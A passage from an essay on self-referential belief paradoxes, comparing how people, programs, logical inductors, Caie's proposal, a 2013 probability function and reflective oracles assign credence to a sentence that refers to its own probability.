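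One reply is that no physical reasoner has exact self-knowledge. This is convincing for people, since Alice probably has no credence precise to three decimal places, and her boss couldn't detect it if she did. The reply is weaker for programs. A program can easily store 0.5 as its credence in H and 1 as its credence in "the stored credence in H is not above 0.5". It then knows exactly what its credence in H is, but it gives different credences to two sentences that it can prove equivalent. If it raises the first number to 1 to match the second, it becomes certain of something false. So a program can have exact self-knowledge of this kind, and the question is whether having it is worth the inconsistency.

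There is a good case for giving up self-knowledge first. Doubting the equivalence means being at most 50% confident of something that arithmetic proves, and Caie's solution needs credences that add up to 1.5. A logical inductor gives up much less, although when the threshold is 50 cents, it is completely unsure which side of that its price is on.

Another objection is that Alice faces one decision rather than a long run. This is a strong objection to relying on logical inductors, because their theorems don't constrain the probability of any single sentence, including Alice's. The 2013 function and the reflective oracle do apply to a single sentence, and both give one half. With the oracle, one half is the real chance, but only because the boss's decision has become random. With the 2013 function, nothing is random. H is true because the function gives it a probability of exactly one half,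 so anyone who can see that number can infer that H is true, while the function still gives it only one half.
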